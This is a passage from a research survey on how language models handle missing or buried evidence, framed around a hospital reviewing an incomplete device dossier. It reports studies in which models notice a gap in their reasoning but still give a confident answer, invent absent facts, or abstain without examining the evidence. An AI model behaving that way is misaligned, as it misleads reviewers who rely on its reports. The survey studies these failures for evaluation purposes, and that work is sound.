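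*Make Position Uninformative* (2026) describes another training method, tested on six models with up to 32 billion parameters. Its average accuracy was not significantly different from a rival method's, but its accuracy at the worst position was higher when there were 20 or 30 documents. Accuracy at the worst position matters more to a reviewer who can't choose where a manufacturer puts unfavorable information.

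The most detailed recent evidence comes from Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*. They took school-level math problems that models can solve and placed each one in the middle or at the end of a long filler text. The filler was similar problems with worked solutions, similar problems without solutions, or ordinary prose from Wikipedia and the news. The table shows the share of problems each model solved, for five of the nine models tested.

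| Model | Solved problems as filler, 64,000 tokens: end | Same filler: middle | Unsolved problems as filler, 8,000 tokens: end | Same filler: middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-v2-Flash | 96% | 8% | 98% | 22% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 100% | 68% | 100% | 44% |
| GLM-5.1 | 96% | 98% | 100% | 64% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 96% | 100% | 68% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 94% | 96% | 98% | 78% |

MiMo-v2-Flash is older than the other four models. When the filler was solved problems, three of the four newer models did about as well in the middle of the text as at the end, even at 64,000 tokens. All four did clearly worse in the middle when the filler problems were unsolved, even at only 8,000 tokens.

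The models could still do the math. When Zhang and colleagues put one copy of the problem in the middle of an 8,000-token text and another at the end, every model scored within 4 percentage points of its result for the end position. In the five older models, 76% of the wrong answers for the middle position matched the answer to a filler problem, compared with 22% for the end position, so the models had apparently solved the wrong problem.

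This makes the result harder to interpret, because a model given a text with dozens of unsolved problems may be unsure which one to answer. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their data don't fully separate this confusion from an effect of position. Each figure is also based on only 50 problems, so the margin of error can be as large as 14 percentage points, but a difference like the one between 100% and 44% is far too large to be due to chance.

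Anyone choosing a model for document review would have trouble finding such figures. Zhang and colleagues looked for seven well-known families of long-context tests in the main results tables that developers published with the four newer models, and found none.

### Length and competing text

In the same experiments, burying a passage in ordinary prose did little harm. At 8,000 tokens, the accuracy of the five older models differed by no more than 4 points depending on whether the passage was at the end or in the middle. The main exception at greater lengths was Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters, which lost 30 points at 64,000 tokens. This suggests that similar text lowers accuracy more than length alone does.

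*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) argues that competition for a model's attention reduces accuracy more than input length does. It reports more than 126,000 trials on five small open models. With neutral filler, four of the five stayed at least 97% accurate up to 4,000 tokens, and one did up to 32,000. Across all the trials, input length explained 2 to 8% of the variation in accuracy loss, while the amount of attention the relevant passage received explained 35 to 58%.

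The simplified picture of attention from earlier shows why competing text could matter more. Suppose a query scores 10 against the relevant passage and 0 against every neutral passage. Even with 1,000 neutral passages, the relevant one gets 96% of the weight. But if five other passages also score 10, the relevant passage gets at most 17%, however short the text is.

Du and colleagues, however, concluded that length does harm by itself, because performance still fell when they hid the added tokens from the model's attention but kept the positions those tokens took up. *Length Is Cheap* disputes that hiding tokens is a fair way to isolate length. But its own models have at most 3 billion parameters, so its result may not hold for the much larger models that people would use to review a dossier.

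The number of things a model has to do in one prompt may also matter. *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026) found that models performed worse as the number of items they had to process in a prompt grew. Adding irrelevant text to the items, which raised their average length from 136 to 326 tokens, barely changed performance. If this applies to the dossier, asking about six kinds of evidence one at a time may be safer than asking about all six together.

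These experiments concern information that is present. A model searching for a passage can stop when it finds it, but it must check the whole text to conclude that a passage is missing, so we might expect length to cause more trouble for gaps. In AbsenceBench, scores on poems fell as length increased, even among inputs under 5,000 tokens. According to Fu and colleagues, length affects needle-in-a-haystack tests only beyond 100,000 tokens.

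Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, tested absent facts in much longer inputs. Roig generated the documents from a database of invented facts, and so knew exactly what each one contained. Some questions asked about people or things that appeared in none of the documents, so any specific answer had to be invented. Others asked for a detail missing from a particular document, which is close to asking for the alarm test result in version A.

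At 32,000 tokens, the best of 35 open-weight models invented answers to 1.2% of the questions about absent facts, and other leading models did so for 5 to 7%. The lowest rate nearly tripled at 128,000 tokens. At 200,000 tokens, all 11 models that could take part exceeded 10%. The groups of models are not identical across lengths, but the rate clearly rises with length.

Models that were good at finding facts could still invent answers when the facts were absent. In one set of runs at 32,000 tokens, GLM 4.5 Air and Qwen3 235B had similar overall accuracy, at 92% and 89%, but GLM invented answers to about 6% of the questions about absent facts and Qwen to 23%. A hospital that chose between them by testing how well they find information could easily miss this difference.

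Roig's results don't settle whether the problem comes from length or from competition among similar facts. The documents came from templates, so a longer input probably contained more documents of the same type and more facts that resembled the missing one. Real dossiers also contain similar facts. A dossier without an alarm test may still have a delivery test, a reliability test and several mentions of alarms, and a model could mistake one of these for the missing evidence.

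### When the declaration is buried

A declared gap is disclosed in a sentence, and that sentence's position and the other text in the document can affect whether the model uses it. A manufacturer could put "We have not run the alarm failure test" in the middle of a long section of its dossier, between similar sentences about tests that it did run. The gap would still count as declared, but the model might process the dossier much as if the sentence weren't there.

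The hospital could check this by repeating the sentence at the end of the dossier, as Zhang and colleagues did with their math problems. If the model then rejects the dossier, it probably made little use of the sentence the first time. The check isn't perfect, because repeating the sentence also emphasizes it. It also can't be used on version A, which doesn't contain the sentence.

A model can find the right evidence and still decide wrongly, so asking it to quote the sentence would show only that it can find it. *EviBench* (2026) tests models on questions about products, sometimes with missing or conflicting evidence. When evidence was both missing and conflicting, open-source models scored 61 to 83% on identifying the right sources but chose the right answer only 6 to 19% of the time.

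Burying evidence can also cause the opposite mistake, where the model reports that evidence is missing when it is there. If the alarm test is on page 150 and the model doesn't use that page, its report will look the same as a correct report about version A. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) cites work by Joren and colleagues in which small models declined to answer or answered wrongly even when the text contained enough information. Large models tended instead to answer when the information was insufficient.

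The software around a model can produce false reports of this kind too. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* notes that a verdict of "insufficient evidence" may come from the model or from a validation rule that overrides the model's verdict. Someone who sees only the final output can't tell which one produced it.

Small error rates add up when a reviewer checks several items. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of overlooking each section that is present, independently of the others. It would then wrongly report at least one section missing from 47% of complete six-section dossiers (1 − 0.9⁶). To stay within the 10% false-alarm limit that Fox and colleagues use, the model could overlook each section at most about 1.7% of the time.

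A false report of this kind is easy to check because it names something that should be in the file, so a person can search the dossier for "alarm" and find page 150. If a model overlooks a silent gap and approves the dossier, the person doesn't know what to search for.

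## Questions the text cannot answer

Roig's questions about absent facts belong to an older type of test, the unanswerable question. A researcher gives a model a text and a question that can't be answered from it, then counts how often the model abstains.

Suppose a nurse gives a model version A of the dossier and asks, "How soon did staff get a warning when the engineers broke a sensor?" This is a *pointed question* because it specifies the evidence needed to answer it, which is one item of the outside standard. The model can search the five sections for a sensor test, find none, and reply that the dossier doesn't give the result. "Should we approve this dossier?" calls for an *open completeness check*. It doesn't specify any evidence to look for, so the model has to supply the whole standard itself, starting with working out that a dosing system needs an alarm test.

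*Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced SQuAD 2.0, the best-known early dataset of this kind. In the previous version, every paragraph contained the answer to its question, so a program could pick the most closely related phrase without checking that it was an answer. For the new version, online workers wrote 53,775 questions whose answers were not in the paragraphs. Each question had to fit the paragraph's subject, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible wrong answer. For example, one worker asked for the name of a 1937 whaling treaty that the paragraph mentions but does not name. The plausible wrong answer is the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940, which the paragraph does name.

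The best of the three programs that Rajpurkar and colleagues tested scored 66.3%, people scored 89.5%, and a program that always abstained would have scored 48.9%. These are a different kind of F1 score, which measures how much an answer's words overlap with the reference answer. About half of the wrong answers that programs and people gave to unanswerable questions were the plausible wrong ones.

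Small models now do well on simple questions of this type. Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, altered SQuAD items to ask for facts missing from the passage, such as how many settlements the Normans controlled. In 94 to 98% of cases, three models with 2 to 7 billion parameters replied that the passage didn't contain the answer. The altered questions may be easier than the originals, so scores on the two sets aren't comparable.

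### Twenty datasets and six kinds of question

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. They sorted the questions into six kinds:

- answer unknown: nobody has an agreed answer
- false premise: the question assumes something untrue
- stale: the answer may have changed since the model's training
- subjective: the answer depends on personal views
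- underspecified context: the text lacks a detail that the answer requires
- underspecified intent: it is unclear what the user wants

Underspecified context is the closest to version A. To make such questions, Kirichenko and colleagues took math and science problems and deleted everything before the final question. This leaves a *missing-premise question*, which lacks a fact needed for the answer. Deleting all the background probably leaves a more obvious gap than removing one section from a long file.

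The main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on a set of known unknowns to nearly zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions. Model size hardly mattered, and on average Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters abstained about as well as the version with 8 billion.

Training for reasoning made abstention worse. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from, and abstention fell by 24% on average, even in math and science, the subjects of the reasoning training. Letting one of the two, s1.1, reason for longer made its answers more accurate, but its abstention stayed flat on one dataset and got worse on another. OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results in a similar test.

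Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that this training rewards definite, correct answers, so a model that practices only on solvable problems never gains by declining to answer. Evidence from Tülu 3, a model family with a published copy from each training stage, partly supports this, because abstention dropped after the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers. But abstention on underspecified contexts had already dropped sharply in the first stage, when the model was learning to follow instructions. They suspect that the training examples included few questions of that kind.

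The 24% figure comes from only two pairs of open models and depends on an automatic judge that agreed with human labels 88% of the time. It also measures abstention, which isn't the same as noticing that evidence is missing.

### Results for newer models

In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran three commercial models from late 2025 on AbstentionBench. The table shows how often each model abstained when it should have, on one dataset for each of four kinds of question.

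| Model | Answer unknown | False premise | Underspecified math | Stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 56% | 62% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 96% | 59% | 68% | 36% |
| Gemini 3 | 83% | 67% | 62% | 20% |

The three models answered about a third of the math problems that lacked a needed fact, so an answer was not reliable evidence that a problem was solvable. They never abstained on a solvable problem, so every abstention was correct. Judging from the percentages, the samples probably contained only a few dozen questions, which is too few to rank the models.

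The effect of reasoning training has also appeared in other models. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning and ordinary versions of models from six open families, with up to 32 billion parameters. Only the reasoning versions had more trouble abstaining than answering, even though the prompt warned that information might be missing. The reasoning versions also did worse than the 83 people in a companion study, although the people had an easier format, in which they first chose between "Answerable" and "Not definitively answerable".

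*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), a study of robot instructions, reports a similar effect in the commercial GPT-5.4 family, where more reasoning effort made models less likely to abstain, perhaps because they used it to devise workarounds. Across six leading models, the abstention rate was only 41% when an instruction referred to an object that wasn't there.

Newer versions are not always better either. In *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether AI agents refrain from acting when they should, GPT-5.1 (41%) and GPT-5.2 (43%) abstained less often on average than GPT-5 (50%). GPT-5.5 reached 53%, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 60%.

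Results differ when a test offers abstention as an answer. *EarthRecord* (2026) asks models about changes in satellite images and lets them answer "insufficient evidence" to any question. That answer is correct for 12 questions. Ten models, most of them recent, gave it in at least 30 of 36 runs, while Kimi K2.5 gave it in 20 and Gemini 3 Flash in 5.

Some of the newest models also chose "insufficient evidence" when the evidence was there. GPT-6 Astra did so in 39% of its runs on questions about recognizing what an image shows, and in most of those runs it never opened an image. It declined 25 of these questions in all three attempts, and Claude Opus 5.5 answered 12 of the 25 correctly every time. When a model abstains without looking at the evidence, we can't tell whether it can notice a gap.

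A fair test therefore needs the same question with and without its correct answer. Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, wrote 194 multiple-choice questions from Arctic research, each with an option to abstain. In a second version of each question, they replaced the correct answer with another wrong one. Across eight models, this raised the abstention rate by only 5 percentage points on average. The model they call ChatGPT Astra abstained on 74% of the questions without a correct answer, but it also abstained on 63% of the questions with one, so the first figure alone would overstate how often it noticed that the answer was missing.

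That small increase doesn't necessarily mean the models were careless. They didn't have the research papers, so a model that didn't already know the finding couldn't tell which version was missing the correct answer, and may reasonably have abstained on both. Version A of the dossier has the same problem.

Instructions also matter. Li and Gu (2026) found in *AbstentionOPSD* that Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters abstained on 48% of unanswerable questions. Two sentences telling it to answer if the information was sufficient and otherwise abstain raised this to 79%, with no wrong abstentions. The sentences don't mention what is missing. They may have prompted the model to check more carefully, or they may have made it willing to report gaps it would have noticed anyway. If the second explanation is right, the 48% is partly due to the model answering despite gaps it had noticed.

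So the 2025 pattern partly holds. Reasoning training still seems to weaken abstention in open models, and leading models from late 2025 answered many missing-premise questions. The newest models mostly abstain when a test offers that option, but some abstain too often.

### When the question fills the gap

Most unanswerable questions give a model nothing to calculate from, but real requests often contain something it can use in place of the missing evidence. An engineer might ask, "Given that the alarm sounds within 5 seconds, how much of the drug could a patient receive before a nurse responds?" The 5-second figure comes from the engineer, and nothing in version A supports it.

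Madiraju tested whether models check such premises. The starting material was GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems. Madiraju left each problem as it was and attached a premise to the question that the problem didn't support. The experiment varied two things:

- *Usability.* A usable premise gave a number for the calculation, such as "Given that Wendi sells each of them for $3". An inert premise gave nothing to calculate with, such as "Given that Wendi was born in Ohio".
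- *Person.* The premise was about someone in the problem or someone who did not appear in it.

This makes four combinations, with 150 items in each. Madiraju gave every item to four models with 2 to 26 billion parameters and recorded whether each response flagged the question as unanswerable from the information given, and whether it committed to an answer. A response could do both or neither. The table shows the results for premises about a person in the problem.

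| Model | Flagged, inert premise | Flagged, usable premise | Answered, inert premise | Answered, usable premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E2B | 85% | 55% | 37% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 67% | 47% | 47% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89% | 74% | 19% | 40% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 91% | 79% | 23% | 49% |

Premises about an absent person had a similar effect. Across both conditions, making the premise usable lowered flagging by 8 to 30 percentage points and raised answering by 9 to 37. All 16 comparisons remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The drop in flagging was smaller in the larger models, but it didn't disappear.

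One problem involved a man called Jones and 14 items without a price. When the question was about the total in dollars and included the detail that Jones was born in Ohio, the model answered that there was no financial information and the total could not be determined. When the question included the detail that Jones sold each item for $3, the model multiplied 14 by 3 and answered $42, without mentioning that the problem itself gave no price.

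The first reply shows that the model could register the missing price, but the second reply wasn't necessarily a mistake. "Given that" normally invites the listener to accept what comes next, and $42 is correct if the price is $3. Madiraju acknowledges this and points out that the prompt had no instruction to reject premises from the question. The experiment shows that models check less when they have something to calculate with, but not that they fail to check when asked.

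Conditional reasoning doesn't explain every response, though. On SQuAD passages, models sometimes wrote that the passage stated the invented premise, which is false under any reading. An engineer who got a reply like that might believe the dossier contained the 5-second result.

In a second experiment, Madiraju compared asking about a missing fact with asserting it. Gemma-4-E2B flagged 87% of the math problems when the question asked for the fact and 49% when it asserted the fact. On SQuAD, its rate fell from 95% to 53%. The two Qwen models flagged at least 94% of the SQuAD questions either way, so the evidence for the effect on written passages comes from only one model.

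In a third experiment, again with only Gemma-4-E2B, Madiraju either deleted an intermediate value from a chain of calculations or replaced it with a wrong one. After a deletion late in the chain, the model still reached the correct answer 98% of the time, compared with 35% after a replacement. The omission did far less harm, presumably because the model could recalculate the missing value from the problem, which it couldn't do with the result of an alarm test.

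The flagging and answering figures come from a program that searches responses for set phrases. A manual check of 40 responses showed that the program's first version had missed 21% of the answers to questions with usable premises, but only 4% of the answers to questions with inert premises. Correcting this made the effect larger, but 40 responses are too few to rule out other errors.

### Judging a solution with a missing step

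Madiraju also had the four models read worked solutions and judge whether each answer followed. Some solutions were intact, some lacked a required step, and some contained an invented supporting fact. The table shows how often each model rejected them.

| Judge | Intact solution | Step deleted | Fact invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E2B | 3.3% | 22.0% | 21.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
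| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0% | 8.0% | 7.3% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 2.0% | 4.7% | 29.3% |

The judges passed 78 to 99% of the solutions with a deleted step. The largest model rejected these solutions barely more often than intact ones, but it rejected 29% of the solutions with an invented fact. Chen and colleagues likewise found that models reviewing lists caught additions more easily than omissions. Madiraju had predicted that judges would be more lenient toward invented facts than toward deleted steps.

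The judges may have been right to pass solutions with missing steps. If a solution omits "14 × 3 = 42" and continues with "42 − 10 = 32", a reader can easily supply the missing line, and the answer does follow. The judges' instructions didn't require solutions to show every step. The high pass rates therefore measure insensitivity to missing steps but don't prove that the judges accepted bad reasoning. Madiraju suggests repeating the test with solutions that are definitely wrong and with an instruction to check for completeness.

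The smallest Qwen model returned "valid" for nearly everything, which leaves little to interpret. The 26-billion-parameter model ran in a compressed form and on different software from the others, so its results may not be due to size alone. All four models are small compared with those a hospital would probably use, on which Madiraju's study has no data.

The dossier differs importantly in whether the reader can infer what is missing. Tests of pump accuracy and studies of nurses don't show that the alarm works when a sensor breaks. A reviewer that passes a solution because the missing step is obvious might still correctly object to version A, or it might not have compared either document with what it should contain.

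### From a pointed question to a whole file

Liu, Gu and colleagues came closer to an open completeness check in *Reverse Thinking Enhances Missing Information Detection in Large Language Models* (2025). They removed information from about half of a set of math problems and asked models directly whether any was missing. GPT-5 caught 90% of the incomplete school-level problems and wrongly flagged 4% of the complete ones. On harder problems, it caught 62% and wrongly flagged 6%.

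They then told the model to work backward by identifying what the problem asks for, listing every condition needed to find it, and checking whether the problem supplies each one. This *enumerate-then-check* method raised GPT-5's detection rates to 94% and 77% and lowered its false-alarm rates to 2%. With this method, the older GPT-3.5-turbo's detection rate on the school-level problems rose from 31% to 83%, but it still called 38% of the complete ones incomplete. Each set contained only about 100 problems.

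The backward method suits math because the goal determines what is needed. One problem gives the age differences between Trent and Jane (5 years) and between Jane and Quinn (3 years), then asks for Trent's age. A model can work back from Trent's age to Jane's to Quinn's, and find that Quinn's is missing. But a model can't deduce the need for an alarm failure test from a request to approve a dosing system, because that requirement comes from regulations and experience with failed pumps.

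Prompts that ask for checking can also make a model less accurate. When Madiraju told Gemma-4-E2B to label each question "answer", "ask" or "reject" before responding, its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 61% to 39%. It correctly rejected 5% of questions with contradictory premises, down from 30%. Madiraju tried only one such prompt on one small model.

A model may even pass a test of unanswerable questions without checking the evidence. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) describes models that learned, through extra training, to abstain on questions about a robot's surroundings. They scored almost as well when the researchers swapped the images at random or removed them, because they had learned which wordings tended to go with unanswerable questions. A hospital can guard against this by asking the nurse's question about both version A and the complete dossier, so that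 only the evidence differs.

If the hospital has a list of the six required items, it can replace its open check with six specific questions, and results on unanswerable questions become a reasonable guide to how the model will perform. Without the list, a high score on such questions shows only that the model can confirm an absence once someone has named the missing item. A model that always reports the missing sensor result when the nurse asks about it could still approve version A without mentioning it if nobody asks. A low score is also ambiguous, because the model may have noticed the gap and answered anyway.

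## Reasoning traces of models that notice a gap and go on

Li and Gu use a math problem about a payphone. After 16 minutes the price drops to 20 cents a minute, and the question is how much a 36-minute call costs. The price of the first 16 minutes is missing. Reasoning models often remark on this within a few sentences of their trace, then assume a price and give a precise total.

The total alone doesn't show whether a model noticed the gap, just as an approval of version A doesn't. One model may have noticed it and assumed 25 cents, while another may have charged 20 cents for the whole call without looking for an earlier price. Their reasoning traces can help distinguish these cases.

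### Detected gaps that models answer anyway

Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, define three measures for questions that lack needed information:

- *Detection rate* is the share of questions where the trace recognizes that something is missing.
- *Overall abstention rate* is the share of questions where the final answer abstains.
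- *Abstention given detection* is the share of detected gaps on which the model abstains.

The commercial and open models that Gu and colleagues tested abstained on only 18.6 to 41.4% of questions with gaps, although they solved most complete questions. The researchers then examined two open models more closely. A 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model detected 45.3% of the gaps and abstained on 18.6% of the questions. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model detected 52.9% and abstained on 21.1%. Both therefore answered about 60% of the questions whose gaps they had detected.

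Gu and colleagues next trained both models with plain reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and rewards make the good ones more likely. A model earned a point for a correct answer or a justified abstention and lost one for abstaining on an answerable question. Afterward, the Qwen model detected 77.8% of the gaps and abstained on 63.6% of the questions, while the DeepSeek model detected 64.7% and abstained on 52.7%.

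These rates set a minimum for how often the models answered after detecting a gap. In 1,000 questions, the Qwen model would detect a gap in 778 and abstain on 636. Even if every abstention followed a detection, it would answer 142 questions after detecting the gap, which is 18% of the 778. The minimum for the DeepSeek model is 120 out of 647, or 19%. Any abstention without a detection would raise these shares.

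The Qwen figure is uncertain because Gu and colleagues also give a detection rate of 69.4% for the same trained model, which lowers the minimum to 8%. But the true shares are probably close to the minimums, because five annotators checked 200 abstaining responses and all 200 mentioned the missing information.

A language model classified which responses counted as detections, and its labels matched human labels on 95.7% of a sample of 300. But its instructions stated that each question lacked necessary information, which may have biased it toward counting responses as detections. The human annotators worked from similar guidelines, so they may have had the same bias.

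### Why the shares differ

Huang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Solving Math Quiz*, gave five reasoning models 1,311 math problems from which they had removed either a premise or the question itself. When the prompt contained only the problem, the models asked for the missing information in about a quarter of cases. Huang and colleagues could read the traces of two models, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 Plus. When these models failed on missing-premise problems, they recognized the need to ask in 19 to 28% of the traces. In one trace, the model concluded that requesting more details was the best approach and drafted a question, but it gave a solution in its final answer.

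This 19 to 28% is a share of failures, while the 60% from Gu and colleagues is a share of detected gaps, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Li and Gu's results show how much the percentage depends on the denominator. In their test of Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters, a judge found that the model recognized the gap in 316 of 404 questions and answered 135 of those 316 anyway. Those 135 questions are 43% of the recognized gaps, 33% of all the questions, and 63% of the 214 questions on which the model failed to abstain properly.

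The table compares all the models before any extra training. The figures for the first two assume that every abstention followed a detection.

| Model | Gaps recognized in the trace | Recognized gaps answered anyway | Failures with recognition in the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, 14 billion (Gu and colleagues) | 45% | 59% | 33% |
| Qwen3, 30 billion (Gu and colleagues) | 53% | 60% | 40% |
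| Qwen3, 4 billion (Li and Gu) | 78% | 43% | 63% |
| DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 Plus (Huang and colleagues) | – | – | 19–28% |

Some of the remaining difference comes from how the studies defined recognition. Huang and colleagues counted traces in which the model recognized a need to ask the user, whereas the other two studies counted any recognition that information was missing. A model can note that a price is missing without considering asking the user for it.

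Their judge also read only the first ten steps of longer traces. The failed traces contained 37 to 80 steps with words such as "wait" or "but" under one prompt and 50 to 85 under another, so the judge read only a small part of many of them and could easily have missed later recognition.

The share rises to between 74% and 81% under a looser definition, which counts any trace where the model tried to deal with the missing premise, for example by assuming a value. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had noticed the gap. But a model can use a typical value out of habit without registering that the problem doesn't supply one, so the looser figure probably overstates how often models notice the gap.

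The type of gap matters too. When the problem had no question, only 1 to 5% of the failed traces recognized the need to ask. The models usually made up a question and answered it. They might similarly make up a purpose if asked to review version A without being told what the review is for.

The evidence therefore doesn't support a general claim that models fail because they ignore gaps they have noticed. The traces showed no recognition of the gap in most failures by the two models that Gu and colleagues studied, but they did show it in most failures by Li and Gu's smaller model.

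### Interrupting the model

A trace contains only what the model writes, so some researchers question the model while it is still reasoning. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave five open models 1,000 unanswerable math problems and told them to reply "I don't know" if information was missing. When the models failed, they either invented the missing details and gave an answer or kept reasoning until they had used up their 10,000 tokens.

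When a failed attempt reached the word "wait" or a paragraph break, Liu and colleagues interrupted it and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the cases where a model had run out of tokens, it could abstain correctly at one of these points. The models could also often explain what was wrong with the question.

"Knowingly" is too strong a word for this, because some of the models may have been undecided rather than aware of the gap and ignoring it. Asking a model to explain why a question is unanswerable tells it that the question is unanswerable, and interrupting it repeatedly gives it many chances to say "I don't know". In the failed attempts, the models said this less often and with less confidence than in attempts that ended in a correct abstention.

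### Signs in the model's internal states

Another approach is to train a small classifier, called a *probe*, to predict some property from the numbers a model computes while processing a question, rather than from its text. Liu and colleagues trained probes to tell answerable from unanswerable problems. Accuracy rose as the reasoning went on, and by the end it exceeded 80% for most models, compared with 50% for guessing. Li and Gu's probes did better still on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3. Given one problem of each kind, they ranked the pair correctly about 96% of the time.

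In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Before each model wrote anything, they compared the scores of its most likely token for starting an answer and its most likely token for starting an abstention. The higher score correctly predicted whether the model would answer or abstain 97.6% of the time. Some of the questions came from a dataset with a supporting document removed, which is fairly close to version A.

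The models leaned less toward answering when questions were unanswerable, but they still favored answering on 27% of these questions. Nguyen and colleagues traced the preference to a small set of components, typically about 5% of the network. Components that promote answering tend to act in earlier layers than those that promote abstaining, which are often too weak to reverse the result.

Strengthening the abstention components reduced unsupported answers from 29.6% to 19.7% but raised unnecessary abstentions from 32.0% to 41.5%. A small classifier that read the components separately chose correctly between answering and abstaining 81% of the time, 12 percentage points more than the models' own preferences, and reduced unnecessary abstentions to 12.7%. The models' internal states therefore contained useful information that their responses did not fully reflect.

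Nguyen and colleagues conclude that such failures are a problem of control, not of knowledge. That may be true of many cases, but the evidence doesn't establish it for each one. The models' own preference scores ranked a random pair of answerable and unanswerable questions correctly 81% of the time on average, so the order was often wrong. The models may have had no useful signal for many of the 27% of unanswerable questions they leaned toward answering.

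In *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, Du and Hu (2026) studied questions that formal rules make impossible to answer, such as the cotangent of an angle where it is undefined. Across 11 models, a single direction in the internal states ranked pairs of possible and impossible questions correctly 94% of the time. This direction had almost nothing in common with the one that leads models to refuse harmful requests. Du and Hu suggest that the models represent the impossibility, but that the refusal mechanism doesn't use this information.

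Du and Hu tested whether the direction affects behavior by pushing the models' internal states along it. In the strongest cases, this changed how often models treated math or code questions as invalid by 33 to 52 percentage points more than a push in a random direction did. For questions whose answer was missing from a passage, the effect was only 4 to 24 points. They couldn't properly test a push in the opposite direction on these questions, because the models already almost never abstained on them. The evidence is therefore weakest for the questions most like a review of the dossier.

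A probe may also succeed by responding to awkward wording instead of missing evidence. The payphone problem, for example, refers to "that price" without having mentioned one. Version A has no such flaw, because readers must know from outside the document that an alarm test is needed. None of these four studies tests whether a model's internal states reflect that kind of absence.

### Training models to act on a detected gap

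If a model detects gaps but answers anyway, training could target the step between detection and the final response. Gu and colleagues do this with *judge-then-solve* training, which makes the model state whether a question is answerable before it tries to solve it. The model lists the information it has, checks whether anything is missing, and writes "answerable" or "unanswerable". If it writes "unanswerable", it must stop reasoning and abstain.

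The model learns this format from 1,091 examples. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for following the format, for acting in line with its own verdict, and for solving or abstaining correctly. A small adjustment discourages long reasoning when the model has failed to abstain.

The table compares this training with the original models, plain reinforcement learning, and a prompt that tells the model to check first whether it has all the necessary information. "Correct" refers to answerable questions. For plain reinforcement learning on Qwen, the table gives the lower of the two reported detection rates.

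| Method | DeepSeek: abstention given detection | DeepSeek: correct | Qwen: abstention given detection | Qwen: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 41.1% | 91.8% | 40.0% | 97.5% |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 81.4% | 90.3% | 91.7% | 96.1% |
| Prompt only | 93.3% | 89.1% | 90.4% | 94.0% |
| Judge-then-solve | 99.8% | 86.8% | 99.3% | 93.4% |

Responses to questions with missing information also shrank from more than 2,600 tokens to about 350. But the prompt alone produced most of the improvement in how often models abstained once they had detected a gap. The format also partly guarantees the near-perfect rates, because it doesn't allow a model to continue after writing "unanswerable".

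Detection improved less consistently. After judge-then-solve training, the DeepSeek model detected 88.7% of the gaps, but the Qwen model detected 72.9%, which is between its two reported rates after plain reinforcement learning. The Qwen model mostly stopped ignoring the gaps it detected, but it still missed more than a quarter of all gaps.

The training may have hurt performance on answerable questions more than the table suggests. After training, the DeepSeek model attempted 92.4% of them and the Qwen model 94.7%, down from 100% for both. The "correct" figures seem to cover only the questions a model attempted, since one intermediate version scored 89.0% correct while attempting 76.8%. If so, DeepSeek went from solving 91.8% of all answerable questions to about 80%, and Qwen from 97.5% to about 88%.

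Three other training methods appeared between August and November 2026. One, by Tsvilodub and colleagues, gives a lower reward the more a model writes after first mentioning the gap. They found that models needed at most about a quarter of their trace to identify the missing information, and that much of the rest might be redundant. Across four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, the method improved abstention by an average of 14.7% and shortened traces by 44%. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by 3 percentage points, compared with 9 for a simple length penalty.

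Li and Gu trained a model on one problem, the payphone call with the missing price. The model learned to imitate a copy of itself that was given the two-sentence instruction to answer if possible and otherwise abstain. After ten updates, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 abstained on 86.1% of unanswerable questions, up from 47.0%. Training on the same problem with the price restored had no such effect.

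The traces suggest that the training mainly changed what the model did after noticing a gap. It recognized 356 of the 404 gaps, up from 316, while the number it recognized but answered anyway fell from 135 to 16. The probes' accuracy barely changed. On answerable questions, the model's accuracy fell from 90.6% to 87.1%, and it wrongly abstained on 3.2%, up from none.

Abstention isn't always the most useful response to a gap. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, reward five kinds of response differently:

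| Response to the missing information | Reward |
|---|---|
| Ask for it | 1.0 |
| Give an answer that depends on it | 0.6 |
| Abstain | 0.3 |
| State an assumption and answer | −0.3 |
| Invent it without saying so | −1.0 |

For version A, a conditional answer might be "approve only if the alarm test shows a warning within 10 seconds". The last two responses, stating an assumption and inventing a result, both go ahead without the evidence, but only the stated assumption shows the hospital that the model noticed the gap.

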